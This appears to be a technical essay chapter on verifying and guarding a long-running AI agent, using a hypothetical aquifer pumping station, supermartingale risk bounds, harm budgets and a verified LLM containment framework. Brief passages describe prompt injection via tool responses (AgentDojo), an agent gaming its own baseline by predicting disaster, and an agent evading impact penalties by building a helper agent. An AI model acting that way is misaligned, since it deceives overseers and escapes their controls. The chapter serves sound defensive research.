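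| Controller | Test runs that kept the repaired rules | Average reward in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed controller, original rules | 0% | −821 |
| Fixed controller, repaired rules | 100% | −1,018 |
| Learned agent, no shield | 0% | −672 |
| Learned agent, shield with the original rules | 0% | −747 |
| Learned agent, shield that repairs itself | 100% | −765 |

The learned agent with the adaptive shield followed the rules with a much smaller loss of performance than the fixed controller. The unshielded agent had the best reward in the table, but it broke the rules.

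The researchers also added a liveness requirement, that the station always eventually clears high water. No controller could guarantee this, because the methane might never go away. They had to assume that the mine keeps having periods of two steps in a row without methane. No log could be used to disprove this assumption, so their monitor can only warn that methane has lasted unusually long. As with the repair crew, a maximum delay such as 12 hours would be more useful.

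In the Seaquest test, the submarine's oxygen began to fall twice as fast as the specification assumed. The repair kept the rule against running out of oxygen and dropped the goals of reaching divers in two of the depth zones. The agent then averaged 59 points, compared with 20 and 22 for the two cautious methods. This difference is uncertain because each method had only five training runs. All three kept their oxygen above zero in every test. The researchers measured success only by oxygen, so the result doesn't show whether the agent met the remaining rescue goals.

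This method could gradually make an agent useless over ten years. Each repair preserves or weakens the guarantees, and no step restores a guarantee if the surroundings return to normal, so a temporary fault in year two could end a service for good. After enough repairs, the agent might be required to do very little, even though every shield was correct for its own specification. The operator can prevent this by setting a minimum level of service that the program may not weaken and by requiring approval for any repair that drops a goal. If no repair can preserve the minimum, the station should shut down and report the problem instead of staying idle.

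### Long tests of language-model agents

Agents built on language models can also stop being useful without doing anything forbidden. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) tested such agents on running a simulated vending machine, which involved ordering stock, setting prices and paying a daily fee. Each task was simple, but a run could use more than 20 million tokens. The best models made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs that went wrong. Agents misread delivery schedules, forgot orders or became absorbed in irrelevant problems, and they rarely recovered from these errors.

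A guard against overspending or forbidden purchases would not intervene when an agent forgets to restock. The failures also had no clear link to when the model's working memory filled up, so a larger memory might not have prevented them.

Those models date from early 2025, and later ones have done much better. In Vending-Bench 2, which Andon Labs released in November 2025, agents start with $500 and run the business for a simulated year. Google reported an average final balance of $574 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and $5,478 for its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 reached about $8,000.

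A final balance can hide a long gap in service. A machine that sells well for ten months and then stands empty for two could still finish with a good profit. For an agent that has to run for ten years, the last two months matter more than the total, because they are the best guide to what happens next. Testers could also report the longest time a customer's request went unmet and whether this time grew during the run, using the timer already in the station's guard.

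## Failure probabilities and comparisons with what would have happened

The last requirement on the station's list is that the chance of a serious failure over the ten years is small, and that the farms are no worse off than they would have been without the agent. Suppose the operator defines "small" as at most 1 per cent. If a flood wrecks the station in year three, the log doesn't show whether the operator was unlucky or the risk was always far above 1 per cent. Ten years without a serious failure wouldn't show that the risk was within the limit either. The log also can't show whether the farms are worse off than they would have been, because it records only what happened with the agent.

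*Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) defines requirements like these exactly. An ordinary requirement is a set of runs, but a hyperproperty is a set of *sets* of runs. A system satisfies the hyperproperty H when T ∈ H, where T is the set of all runs the system can produce. "The mean response time in each run is under a second" is an ordinary requirement, but "the mean response time over all runs is under a second" is a hyperproperty, because fast runs can make up for slow ones.

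A hyperproperty is a *safety hyperproperty* if each violation can be proved from a finite set of finite logs, whatever other runs the system has. For example, if the station's public reports must not depend on the farms' private records, two logs with the same public inputs but different reports prove a violation.

The 1 per cent limit is a safety hyperproperty only if the logs record the probability of each step, which is one of the ways Clarkson and Schneider represent random systems. A finite set of failing logs whose probabilities add up to more than 1 per cent then proves a violation. Real logs don't record these probabilities, so even 100 failures in 100 runs would not prove a violation, though they would be overwhelming evidence of one.

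A guard removes some of a system's possible runs. Removing runs can't break an ordinary requirement or a safety hyperproperty, but it can break other hyperproperties. In Clarkson and Schneider's example, a system may output 0, 1 or a secret bit, so its possible outputs don't depend on the secret. If someone removes the first two options, the system always outputs the secret. Similarly, if the station inspects its fence at an unpredictable hour and a guard blocks inspections at every hour but one to save power, thieves can learn the schedule.

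### How small risks add up

Let p be the chance of a serious failure in one step. If the steps are independent, the chance of at least one failure in N steps is

1 − (1 − p)^N.

| Chance of failure per step | Over ten years | Over thirty years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 99.5% | more than 99.9% |
| 1 in 10 million | 40.9% | 79.4% |
| 1 in 100 million | 5.1% | 14.6% |
| 1.9 in a billion | 1.0% | 3.0% |

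A total of 1 per cent over the station's 5,259,600 steps therefore allows only about 1.9 failures per billion steps.

The steps of a real station are not independent, but the chance of at least one failure is still at most the sum of the chances for the separate steps. For a chance of 1 in 100 million per step, the sum is 5.3 per cent, barely more than the 5.1 per cent for independent steps. The formula also remains a valid upper limit if p is at least as large as the chance of failure in the next step *given anything that has happened so far*. This condition is demanding because p must then be large enough for the minute after a sensor breaks as well as for an ordinary minute.

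Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, use both calculations to combine the safety layers of an LLM agent. If they know how likely each layer is to work given that the earlier ones worked, they multiply these probabilities. If they know only each layer's separate chance of failure, they add these. They list estimating such probabilities from dependent data as an open problem.

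Testing alone can't establish a risk this low. To rule out a total risk above 1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, the operator would need 299 independent ten-year runs without a failure, or nearly 3,000 years of operation, so the risk estimate has to come mostly from a model of what can go wrong.

### A function whose expected value never rises

An ordinary inductive invariant rules out failure completely. Its probabilistic counterpart is a function V that gives each state a number and meets three conditions:

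1. V is never negative, and it is at least 1 in every failure state.
2. V is at most 0.01 in every starting state.
3. From any other state, the expected value of V after the next step is at most its present value.

Mathematicians call the resulting sequence of values a *supermartingale*, and V a supermartingale certificate. If the agent chooses its own actions, the third condition must hold for every action the guard permits. The chance that the system *ever* fails is then at most 1 per cent.

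To prove this, suppose that V keeps its value after the first failure. Its expected value still never rises, so after N steps it is at most 0.01. Let q be the chance that the system has failed by then. V is at least 1 in the runs that have failed and at least 0 in the others, so its expected value is at least q. Therefore q ≤ 0.01. This is true for every N, so it is also true of the whole endless run. The general form is *Ville's inequality*, for any λ above 0:

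P(V ever reaches λ) ≤ (starting value of V) / λ.

*SCARCE* (2026), a paper on rare events, proves it in much the same way.

An ordinary inductive invariant is a special case. Let V be 0 in the states that satisfy the invariant and 1 elsewhere. The third condition then requires every step from a state in the invariant to stay inside it with probability 1, and the chance of failure is 0.

For a case with real risk, suppose that each emergency repair has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a serious failure, that nothing else can cause one, and that the guard permits at most ten repairs. With m repairs left, let V be m/1,000 before a failure and 1 after it. An ordinary minute doesn't change V. The expected value after a repair is

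0.001 × 1 + 0.999 × (m − 1)/1,000,

which is at most m/1,000. V starts at 10/1,000, so the total risk is at most 1 per cent whether the station runs for ten years or a hundred.

A limit without a time horizon is also possible when a system tends to move away from danger. Suppose a cooling tank gains a litre each minute with probability 2/3 and loses one with probability 1/3, and the station fails if the tank runs dry. With x litres in the tank, V = (1/2)^x meets the third condition:

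2/3 × (1/2)^(x+1) + 1/3 × (1/2)^(x−1) = (1/2)^x.

If the tank starts with 7 litres, the chance that it ever runs dry is at most 1/128, or about 0.8 per cent. But this assumes the tank never gets full.

### Limits that grow with time

Suppose instead that the tank holds 28 litres and any excess overflows. A full tank can only stay full or lose a litre, so the expected value of V rises by (1/2)^28/3, and the third condition fails.

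A weaker condition often still holds, which is that the expected value of V rises by at most c per step. To get a limit for N steps, we can add an allowance for the steps still to come. After k steps, let

W = V + c(N − k).

In each step, the expected value of V rises by at most c and the allowance falls by c, so the expected value of W never rises. W is non-negative until step N and at least 1 after a failure, so Ville's inequality gives

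P(failure within N steps) ≤ (starting value of V) + cN.

*Bounding Stochastic Safety* (Cosner, Culbertson and Ames, 2024) proves the equivalent result for control systems. According to *On the Construction of Barrier Certificate* (2025), most existing safety certificates for random systems use this kind of condition.

If the 28-litre tank starts full, its risk of running dry is at most 0.65 per cent over ten years and 1.96 per cent over thirty. If it ran forever, it would certainly run dry eventually, because at any minute there is some chance that the next 28 losses will come in a row. Each extra litre of capacity halves these upper bounds, so a 30-litre tank would bring the thirty-year risk below 0.5 per cent.

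If every step has at least some fixed chance of failure whatever the agent does, no limit below 100 per cent on the probability of failure can hold for an endless run. Noise with no maximum size can cause this. In an example from Cosner and colleagues, a controller tries to keep a number between −1 and 1, but each step adds normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1. The best the controller can do is aim for 0, which still leaves about a 32 per cent chance of failing at each step and only about a 2 per cent chance of lasting ten steps.

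A wider range reduces the risk per step but never removes it. If the number only had to stay between −6 and 6, the chance of failure would be about 2 in a billion per step, or roughly 1 per cent over the station's ten years. If the noise is unbounded, the operator therefore has to state how long the station will run.

The choice of method can also greatly change the result. Suppose random recharge makes the aquifer's deficit fluctuate, and the agent adjusts its pumping so that the deficit is never expected to rise. The deficit is now 9.8 million litres, and the limit is 10 million. If V is the deficit divided by the limit, Ville's inequality guarantees only that the chance of ever exceeding the limit is at most 98 per cent.

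Cosner and colleagues get stronger results from *Freedman's inequality*, which also uses the size of the random changes. Suppose the deficit never exceeds its expected value by more than 70 litres in a minute, and the standard deviation of each minute's change is at most 20 litres. The upper bound on the risk then falls to less than 0.01 per cent over ten years and about 4 per cent over thirty. The changes don't have to be independent from one minute to the next, but the agent has to pump less if a drought lowers the expected recharge.

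### When the assumed odds are wrong

These limits depend on the probabilities in the world model, and a valve may fail more often in year nine than when it was new. One remedy is a certificate that covers a range of probabilities. For the tank without a top, V = (1/2)^x works whenever the chance of gaining a litre is at least 2/3.

Mallik and Žikelić (2026), in *Supermartingale Certificates for Parametric MDPs*, search for such certificates automatically. They treat each unknown number, such as a failure rate, as a state variable that never changes. A certificate for this larger model covers every value in the unknown number's range. Their program handles models written with polynomials, and they tested it on random walks. However, when the program searches for a strategy, it may find a different one for each value of the unknown number. An agent can use such a strategy only if it can measure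 that number.

Another remedy is to check the certificate while the system runs. This is difficult because V can rise by chance in any one step even if its expected value doesn't. Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates*, treat the check as a series of bets against the certificate. Their monitor starts with a wealth of 1. Before each step it chooses a stake between 0 and 1, and after the step it multiplies its wealth by

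1 + stake × score.

The score is positive if the certificate's value rose by more than the certificate allows on average. Scaling keeps the score from falling below −1, so the wealth never becomes negative.

If the certificate is valid, the expected score is never above 0, so the wealth is a supermartingale. By Ville's inequality, a monitor that raises an alarm when the wealth reaches 100 therefore has at most a 1 per cent chance of ever raising a false alarm, even if it runs for decades.

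In the paper's main example, a robot climbs a hill in small steps, and the certificate assumes that it slips backwards a quarter of the time. A slip scores 3/4 and a forward step scores −1/4. With a stake of one half, a slip multiplies the wealth by 1.375 and a forward step multiplies it by 0.875, so the average multiplier is 1 if the assumption is right. If the robot slips half the time, the wealth typically reaches 100 in about 50 steps.

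The guarantee covers false alarms but not missed violations, which Giacobbe and colleagues measured only by experiment. The method also works poorly if V changes only when a disaster happens, because the monitor has no useful data before then. It could detect a change in the tank's odds, because the water level moves every minute, but it couldn't detect a tenfold rise in the risk of each emergency repair until a repair had gone wrong.

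### Harm per step and harm per run

A guard can meet a per-step risk target and still be useless. If every ten-year run of the station ended in disaster, the rate would be one disaster in 5,259,600 steps, or less than 2 in 10 million.

*G-CARB* (Yu, Partovi Nia and colleagues, 2026) reports this problem in logs from AgentDojo, a test in which instructions hidden in tool responses try to redirect an LLM agent. Using 984 runs from each of two models, they calculated what would have happened if a guard had stopped each run at its first suspicious action. One guard was set to limit the number of harmful events per action. It kept this rate within the limit, but at three of the four settings the share of runs with harm was the same as with no guard (13.3, 13.3 and 22.5 per cent).

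Guards set to limit the share of harmful runs kept the average share within budget. Comparing them with the guard that had a per-step target doesn't isolate the effect of setting the target per run, because the per-step guard also saw only the proposed action and not the history. But a low rate of harm per step is provably compatible with frequent harm per run, however good the measurements are.

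Their own method, CARB, gives each proposed action a risk score and stops the run if the score is above a threshold. To choose the threshold, it replays n logged runs and counts those in which harm occurs before the stop. It then takes the highest threshold for which

(1 + number of harmful runs) / (n + 1) ≤ the risk budget.

(The G-CARB version selects which past events the scorer sees.) The expected share of harmful runs, averaged over the choice of logs and the next run, is then within the budget.

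This method needs too much data for a ten-year station. A budget of 1 per cent requires at least 99 logged runs, and if there are exactly 99, all of them must be free of harm. The runs must also be *exchangeable*, meaning that their order does not affect their joint probabilities. If the climate or the farms change, old runs may no longer resemble the next one.

### A budget of expected harm

An operator without 99 old runs could instead limit the risk the agent takes within one run. *CASEL* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes a ledger for this. Before each action, the system estimates the chance of failure and multiplies it by the harm a failure would do. If the agent acts without further checks, the system adds this amount to the ledger. If the addition would push the total over the budget B, the system must send the action for more scrutiny.

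Zhang and colleagues prove that the expected harm from the unchecked actions is then at most B. The proof requires each charge to be at least the action's true expected harm, given all the information the system has when it decides.

The ledger is also a supermartingale certificate. Let V be the harm so far plus the budget remaining. An action with charge a reduces the remaining budget by a and raises the expected harm by at most a, so the expected value of V never rises. If a disaster counts as 1 unit of harm and B is 0.01, the chance that an unchecked action ever causes a disaster is at most 1 per cent. The earlier rule of ten repairs is such a ledger, with a charge of 0.001 per repair.

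The condition on the charges is hard to meet. Suppose the system estimates a 1 per cent risk for each action in a group, but half of the actions really have a 2 per cent risk and the other half have none. The estimate is calibrated, meaning that it is right on average, but an agent that mostly chooses from the riskier half takes on almost twice the risk recorded in the ledger. Zhang and colleagues note that calibration therefore isn't enough. The ledger also leaves out any harm from actions that went through further checks.

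In the simulation, adding the budget raised the share of 20-action runs with a serious harmful effect from 7.02 to 11.82 per cent, with the same amount of computing. Once the budget's ledger was full, the system had to scrutinize low-risk actions late in a run. The simulation assumed how well each kind of check works, so these figures don't predict the results for real agents. But they do suggest that a budget is a poor way to decide where to use limited checks, even if it can cap the total risk.

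### Running a baseline beside the real system

For the second half of the station's requirement, we need to compare the real run with another one. The usual method is to combine the two runs into a single run whose states are pairs. Clarkson and Schneider proved that this works for any safety hyperproperty whose violations can always be shown with at most k logs, because such a requirement is equivalent to an ordinary safety property of k copies of the system running side by side. *Verifying Hyperproperties with Temporal Logic of Actions (TLA)* uses the same idea to check hyperproperties with tools made for Lamport's specification language.

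Here the second copy is auxiliary state, a simulation of the world without the agent. Suppose other wells also draw from the aquifer, and the recharge depends on the rain. In one minute, let p be the station's draw, q the draw of the other wells and r the recharge. The real deficit d and the simulated deficit b change as follows:

d′ = max(0, d + p + q − r)
b′ = max(0, b + q − r).

The requirement is that the station never leaves the aquifer more than 100,000 litres below the level it would have had without the station. As a condition on pairs of states, this is

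0 ≤ d − b ≤ 100,000.

Both deficits start at 0, so the condition holds initially. The other wells and the rain affect both deficits equally, unless one deficit reaches 0, in which case the gap can only shrink. The gap therefore grows by at most p in one minute, and the guard permits a draw only if d − b + p is at most 100,000. The guard always permits a draw of 0, so the condition is a controlled invariant.

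Unlike the fixed limit of 10 million litres, this requirement doesn't hold the station responsible for drought or the other wells, because they raise both deficits together. But rain closes the gap between them only if the aquifer would have been full without the station. If the other wells keep the aquifer below full for five years, the station can pump for only about 14 hours in total during that period.

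### Where the baseline starts

The simulation above starts when the agent starts and runs for ten years. It could instead restart at every step from the real state, to show what would happen if the agent did nothing *now*. This needs a much shorter simulation, but it can allow slow changes to accumulate. Each minute of pumping at the full rate leaves at most 120 litres less in the aquifer than if the station had paused for that minute. A limit of 120 litres on this difference would therefore never block the pump, which is the same mistake as limiting each step instead of the total.

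A restarted baseline can also fail to count harm that the agent has already set in motion. Suppose the agent opens a sluice and the water takes an hour to reach a field. Half an hour later, the simulation of doing nothing starts with the sluice open, so it includes the flood. The agent then gets no credit for closing the sluice and no penalty for leaving it open. Simulating further ahead when the agent first opens the sluice would count the flood, but only if the simulation predicts it.

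A baseline fixed at the start has a different problem. Suppose the agent puts out a fire in year two that would have destroyed an orchard. If the operator penalises every difference from the baseline, the agent can reduce its penalty by destroying the orchard. Requiring only that the farm be no worse off than the baseline removes this incentive, but still allows the agent to destroy the orchard because the farm would have lost it anyway.

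Researchers studying side effects faced the same choice when they tried to train low-impact agents. In 2018, Victoria Krakovna and colleagues proposed *relative reachability*, which penalises an agent for making states harder to reach than they would be from a baseline state. In 2019, Alexander Turner and colleagues proposed *attainable utility preservation*, which penalises an action for changing how well the agent could pursue a set of other goals, compared with doing nothing at that step. Krakovna and colleagues also adopted a baseline that restarts at each step. In one of their examples, an agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt. If the baseline is fixed at the start, the agent then has a reason to put the vase back, because the vase would have fallen and broken if the agent had done nothing.

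Stuart Armstrong later argued that an agent could get around the penalty for changing its own abilities by building a second agent to act for it. Unlike an invariant, these methods subtract a penalty from the agent's reward, so an agent may still cause a large side effect if the reward is high enough. A guard would need a firm limit on the measure's total over the run.

### Who can simulate ten years of inaction

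A simulation of the aquifer can use the rainfall that the station measures, so it doesn't have to forecast the weather. It still has to predict how the aquifer would respond, and small errors accumulate. If the simulation gets the recharge wrong by 1 litre a minute and the aquifer never refills, the error reaches 100,000 litres, the whole permitted gap, in 69 days. After ten years it is more than 5 million litres.

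People are much harder to simulate. The paired runs assumed that the other wells would draw the same amount with or without the station. Without the station, the farmers might have drilled more wells, planted different crops or sold their land. After a few years, the comparison depends on many decisions that nobody made, and no measurement can show whether the simulation got them right. An agent that calculates its own baseline can also make its service look better by predicting a disaster in its absence.

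A comparison with real farms avoids some of this guesswork. If the operator randomly chooses which of several similar valleys get an agent, the valleys without one show what tends to happen otherwise. This measures the average effect, so it can't prove that any one farm is no worse off. The valleys also have to be separate, because stations with an agent would affect the comparison group if they shared an aquifer with it.

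A baseline agreed in advance is more practical for a guard. For example, the farmers and the operator could set a minimum daily supply for each farm based on the five years before the agent arrived. "No farm that asks for its minimum gets less" is a safety property of a single run, and the guard can enforce it with a daily deadline if the station has enough water and fuel. The farmers can check it from their own water meters. It doesn't establish what would have happened without the agent, and a farm that would have prospered anyway may still be worse off.

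## Combining the requirements and checking the result

Most of the station's requirements now have their own condition and proof. The agent has to satisfy all the requirements at once, and it may be unable to maintain two conditions together even if it can maintain either alone.

### When conditions combine

If A and B are both inductive invariants of the same system, then "A and B" is too. Every starting state satisfies both. A step from a state that satisfies both leads to a state that satisfies A, because A is inductive, and B, because B is inductive. The same argument works for any number of conditions.

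Two controlled invariants may be impossible to maintain together, because the action that preserves one may break the other. For example, if a hut has only one socket, the agent can run either a heater or a fan each minute, but not both.

| Action | Pipes a minute later | Air a minute later |
|---|---|---|
| Run the heater | warm | full of gas |
| Run the fan | frozen | clear |

"The pipes are warm" and "the air is clear" are each controlled invariants, because the agent can run the heater every minute to maintain the first, or the fan every minute to maintain the second. But when both conditions hold, every action breaks one of them, so their conjunction is not a controlled invariant.

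Adding guards can hide this problem. Suppose one guard blocks the fan to protect the pipes and another blocks the heater to protect the air. If the model contains only the heater and fan steps, no remaining step can break either condition, so the proof succeeds. In the real hut, the pipes freeze and the gas builds up while both machines are off. The model needs a step for doing nothing, and the agent needs an action that both guards permit.

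In *Compatibility of Multiple Control Barrier Functions for Constrained Nonlinear Systems*, Cohen, Lavretsky and Ames (2025) call constraints *compatible* in a state if a single action satisfies them all. They note that most results on control barrier functions, a common tool for building guards, cover only one constraint. They prove compatibility for machines that have one control for each quantity to be kept within limits and can steer each quantity independently. Their proof assumes that the controls can be arbitrarily strong, whereas a real pump has a maximum rate.

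According to *On exploration requirements for learning safety constraints* (Massiani, Heim and Trimpe, 2021), a guard that already works will still work with added prohibitions if every state it covers keeps at least one permitted action. The paper's model has no outside disturbances. With disturbances, the remaining action must also be safe whatever the surroundings do.

### The largest condition the agent can keep

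When two conditions conflict, the agent may still be able to keep a stricter condition that implies both. An algorithm can search for one by starting with all the states that satisfy both conditions and deleting every state from which no single action is sure to lead to a remaining state. Each round of deletion may leave other states without a safe action, so the algorithm repeats the step until nothing changes. In a model with finitely many states, the result is the largest controlled invariant that implies both conditions. In the hut, only one state satisfies both conditions, and the first round deletes it.

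A largest controlled invariant always exists because combining controlled invariants with "or" gives another controlled invariant, though combining them with "and" may not. If A and B are controlled invariants, the agent can stay within "A or B" by taking the action that preserves A from a state in A and the action that preserves B from a state in B. *Characterization, Verification and Computation of Robust Controlled Invariants for Monotone Dynamical Systems* (2023) derives from this fact that a unique largest set exists. In *SafeSpace* (2026), Ong, van Wijk and colleagues used the same fact in spacecraft simulations to merge several small safe regions, each with its own controller, into a larger one.

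### The station's water conflict

Suppose the farms request 80,000 litres a day. The aquifer regains only 50 × 1,440 = 72,000 litres.

The agent can satisfy either requirement separately. It can stay within the permitted deficit by never drawing more than 50 litres a minute. It can meet every request within a day because pumping 80,000 litres takes about 667 minutes. The guard for the service deadline would start the pump when the oldest request is 773 minutes old.

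But serving every request adds 8,000 litres a day to the deficit, which reaches 10 million litres after 1,250 days, or about 3.4 years. The deadline guard then turns the pump on while the deficit guard blocks it. If the deficit takes priority, the station can deliver only 72,000 litres a day. If requests arrive evenly, the wait grows by a ninth of a day each day, so deliveries start to miss the deadline about nine days later.

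A one-year trial would pass. After 365 days the deficit would be 2.92 million litres, 29 per cent of the limit, and the station would have met every request on time. An attentive operator might notice the deficit rising steadily, but the log would contain no violations or blocked actions.

The deletion procedure does find the conflict. If each day is one step in which the station has to deliver all 80,000 litres, the first round deletes every state with a deficit above 9,992,000 litres, because another day of service would exceed the limit. Each later round lowers the bound by another 8,000 litres. After 1,250 rounds only states with a deficit of 0 remain, and the next round deletes those too. So no agent, however capable, can meet both conditions forever.

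For a run of fixed length, the deficit d also has to leave room for the m days of service still to come:

d + 8,000m ≤ 10,000,000.

At the start of the ten years, m is 3,653, so the left side is about 29.2 million and the condition fails in the starting state.

Other conflicts depend on the order of events. Suppose the operator also limits the pump to one start in any 24 hours. The station starts the pump at 9:00, serves a ten-minute request and stops. At 9:11 another farm asks for 100 minutes of pumping. The pump can't start again until 9:00 the next day, 11 minutes before the deadline. A trial would reveal this conflict only if requests arrived in such an order.

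### What the station can sustain

Let D be the daily demand in litres. Over N days, the deficit grows by N(D − 72,000) if D is above 72,000, so the station can meet the demand only if

D ≤ 72,000 + 10,000,000/N.

| Length of the run | Highest daily demand the station can meet |
|---|---|
| 1 year | about 99,000 litres |
| 10 years | about 74,700 litres |
| 30 years | about 72,900 litres |
| No fixed end | 72,000 litres |

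A one-year trial would therefore pass even with demand more than a third above what the aquifer can sustain. The simplest repair is to keep demand within the recharge of 72,000 litres a day. The operator could agree this limit with the farms or find another source for the remaining 8,000 litres. A demand of 74,700 litres a day would work for exactly ten years, but it would leave the aquifer at its limit and rule out an extension.

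Fuel sets another limit. After the 30 litres for the shutdown, 5,970 litres remain for 5,259,540 minutes of operation. Average fuel use can therefore be at most

5,970 / 5,259,540 ≈ 0.00114 litres a minute.

The highest ordinary rate, 0.002 litres a minute, is well above this. A one-year trial would also miss the conflict. If the station burns fuel only while pumping, it can pump for about 817 minutes a day within the permitted average. Meeting a demand of 72,000 litres takes 600 minutes, so the water runs short before the fuel does.

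The conditions can also affect each other from minute to minute. For example, the pump may start only when the valve is open, so if opening the valve and queuing a start each take a minute, the guard for the daily deadline has to act when the oldest request is 838 minutes old instead of 840.

### Rules that leave no way forward

A station can obey every prohibition so far and still be unable to do what it must do later. *Machine closure* excludes this. *Safety, Liveness, and Fairness* (Lamport, 2019) defines a safety property S and a liveness property L as machine closed if every finite sequence of states that satisfies S can be extended to an infinite sequence that satisfies both S and L. *Fairness and Hyperfairness* (Lamport, 2000) describes such a system as one that can never "paint itself into a corner".

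In an example from the 2019 paper, a number x starts at 1, and each step that changes it multiplies it by a whole number from 2 to 7. S allows all of these steps. L requires x to be odd infinitely often. Once x is multiplied by an even number, it stays even forever, so L can no longer be satisfied. Lamport calls specifications like this hard to understand, because the list of possible steps no longer determines which steps are allowed. They are also hard to enforce, because a guard that checks only S would permit multiplying by 2.

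The station has the same problem if S consists of the world model and the rule that fuel never falls below zero, and if L requires every ordered shutdown to finish eventually. Requiring a fuel reserve solves the problem by ruling out states with too little fuel to finish a shutdown.

In *Safety Liveness Decomposition and Machine Closure*, a message to users of his specification language, Leslie Lamport states that any property can be written as a machine-closed pair. P̄, the smallest safety property containing the requirement, gives such a pair because every finite opening that P̄ allows can be continued to meet the whole requirement. In practice, he recommends building the liveness part only from fairness assumptions about steps that the model already allows, so that any finite run can continue by taking those steps whenever they are possible.

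The model with the impossible 45-minute shutdown promise is not machine closed, because time can't continue past the deadline once a command arrives.

Machine closure guarantees only that a good continuation exists. As with shutdown, anything the station must do unaided needs the stronger condition that the agent or the guard can force it to happen.

### Five checks

Let Inv be all of the station's conditions joined by "and". Five checks, in this order, test whether it works.

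1. Every starting state satisfies Inv. The operator should use actual readings from the first day, including the fuel in the tank and the depth of the aquifer.
2. Every possible step from a state in Inv leads to a state in Inv. This includes steps by the surroundings, such as power cuts, new requests and shutdown orders.
3. Inv implies each of the original requirements. Somebody who knows the station should compare the formulas with the plain-language list.
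4. In every state that satisfies Inv, at least one action passes all the guards together. Doing nothing counts only if its consequences also satisfy Inv.
5. Inv has real content. Each variable it mentions changes when the corresponding event happens, and some possible run includes that event.

The checks catch different mistakes. The condition "false", which no state satisfies, passes the checks on steps and requirements but fails the check on the start. The condition "true" passes the checks on the start and the steps, but it doesn't imply the requirements.

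*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* illustrates the check on actions with a car that is two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles an hour. The car hasn't hit the wall, so its present state is allowed, but no available action can prevent the crash.

A condition that passes the other checks may still be *vacuous*, meaning that it holds only because nothing in the model could break it. Suppose the station's limit is three floods, and the model has a flood counter that no step increases. The counter stays at 0, so "at most three floods" passes every earlier check, even if the real station floods every month. An engineer can find this mistake by searching the model for a run in which the counter rises. The engineer can also remove the guard from the model and confirm that the proof then fails.

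### Proving a guard for any AI

In *Containment Verification*, Moon and Varshney (2026) applied these ideas to working software by verifying PocketFlow, a small framework that connects an LLM to files and tools. A PocketFlow agent is a graph of tasks, and the action each task produces determines which task runs next.

The proof treats the AI as an arbitrary source of typed actions. At each step, it may return any action of the four kinds that the framework's interface allows. The result therefore holds for any AI that can act only through this interface. It consists of three invariants:

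- Every file the agent has read is inside a chosen folder.
- Every tool the agent has called is on an approved list.
- The number of steps never exceeds a fixed maximum.

The framework records past reads and tool calls in lists, so each condition refers to a single state. The step limit is a budget.

The proof uses an abstract model of the rules and a detailed model of how the framework operates. It proceeds in four stages.

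1. The abstract model obeys the rules whatever actions arrive. The proof checks its starting state and then every step.
2. The starting states of the two models match.
3. Every step of the detailed model has a matching abstract step with the same action.
4. If the abstract step obeys the rules, so does the detailed one.

By induction, every run of the detailed model has an abstract run with the same actions, so the detailed run also obeys the rules. The induction required strengthening the invariant, for example by adding the condition that the length of the recorded history agrees with the step counter. The models represent a rejected action as a step with no outside effect.

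Claude models generated the specifications and proofs, and Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker, verified them. Dafny took 1.2 to 2.5 seconds to check each path between tasks. Generation used 1.6 to 3.4 million tokens per run, over four runs on two example agents.

One of the verified specifications was partly vacuous. The agent was supposed to read only documents on an approved list, but the template for the safety rules had a field for tool calls and none for documents. When the Claude model that wrote the rules could see the agent's program, it detected the mismatch and left the list of tool calls empty throughout. "Every tool call is on the approved list" was then true in every reachable state, and no rule covered the documents.

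Moon and Varshney had built three tests to catch bad specifications. Each specification had to be well formed, and its proof had to fail both when they emptied the invariant and when they introduced a deliberate error. The vacuous specification passed all three because the tests checked the proof's structure, not whether each safety rule had content. When the Claude model could not see the program, it recorded documents in the field for tool calls, and the rule became meaningful again. The researchers recommend also checking that each list can be non-empty in some reachable state.

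The method does not cover properties that depend on the meaning of what an AI writes, such as truthfulness, deception and manipulation. It also does not cover effects that bypass the interface, including direct network access, operating system faults and hardware failures. The detailed model leaves out timing and concurrent processes. The result also depends on the choice of actions. If one permitted action is "run any command", the guarantee is only as strong as the restrictions on that command. All three invariants are prohibitions, so an agent that does nothing satisfies them.

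### When the world leaves the model

A proof for the station depends on the world model in the same way. The model has to allow every step that can occur in year nine as well as in year one. By then the flow meter may be less accurate, the valve may leak, an engineer may have fitted a larger pump, and new wells may have lowered the recharge.

Suppose the recharge falls from 50 to 45 litres a minute at the end of year five, while the farms keep taking 72,000 litres a day. The true deficit then grows by 7,200 litres a day, but the ledger still uses the old recharge rate, so it shows no lasting increase. If the aquifer was nearly full when the change began, the true deficit passes 10 million litres after about 1,389 days, in year nine. Every step of the proof is still correct if the recharge stays at 50 litres a minute, but that assumption no longer holds.

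One remedy is to allow for more possibilities from the beginning. *Characterization, Verification and Computation of Robust Controlled Invariants for Monotone Dynamical Systems* shows that a controlled invariant for a wide range of disturbances remains one if the range narrows or the agent gains extra actions. But a wider range leaves fewer states that the agent can keep safe. If the model allows for a recharge as low as 45 litres a minute, the farms can count on only 64,800 litres a day in the long run. The operator therefore has to decide which changes to include in the proof and which to watch for.

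Each assumption to watch needs a measurement that could refute it and a planned response.

| Assumption | Measurement | Fallback |
|---|---|---|
| The recharge is at least 50 litres a minute | water level in a separate test well | stop pumping until the ledger has a corrected deficit and a lower recharge |
| Requests need at most 600 minutes of pumping in 24 hours | total of the requests as the farms send them | refuse the excess by the agreed formula |
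| The flow meter reads at most 5 per cent low | time taken to fill a tank of known size | assume a larger error until someone repairs the meter |
| The pump runs only when the guard permits it | electricity use of the pump | cut the pump's power with a separate switch |

A more general monitor can detect some changes that nobody listed. The world model is a formula about two successive states, so the monitor can test each consecutive pair of readings against it. If the aquifer falls on a day without pumping, the monitor raises an alarm even if no requirement has failed yet. It can detect only changes that affect its readings, and only after they happen.

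The guard also needs a reserve for the time before the monitor detects a change. If the recharge stopped completely, the ledger would understate the deficit by up to 72,000 litres a day. If the station checks the test well every 30 days, this error could reach 2.16 million litres, so the guard should stop the ledger at 7.84 million litres instead of 10 million. With daily checks, a reserve of 72,000 litres would be enough if the test well shows the change within a day.

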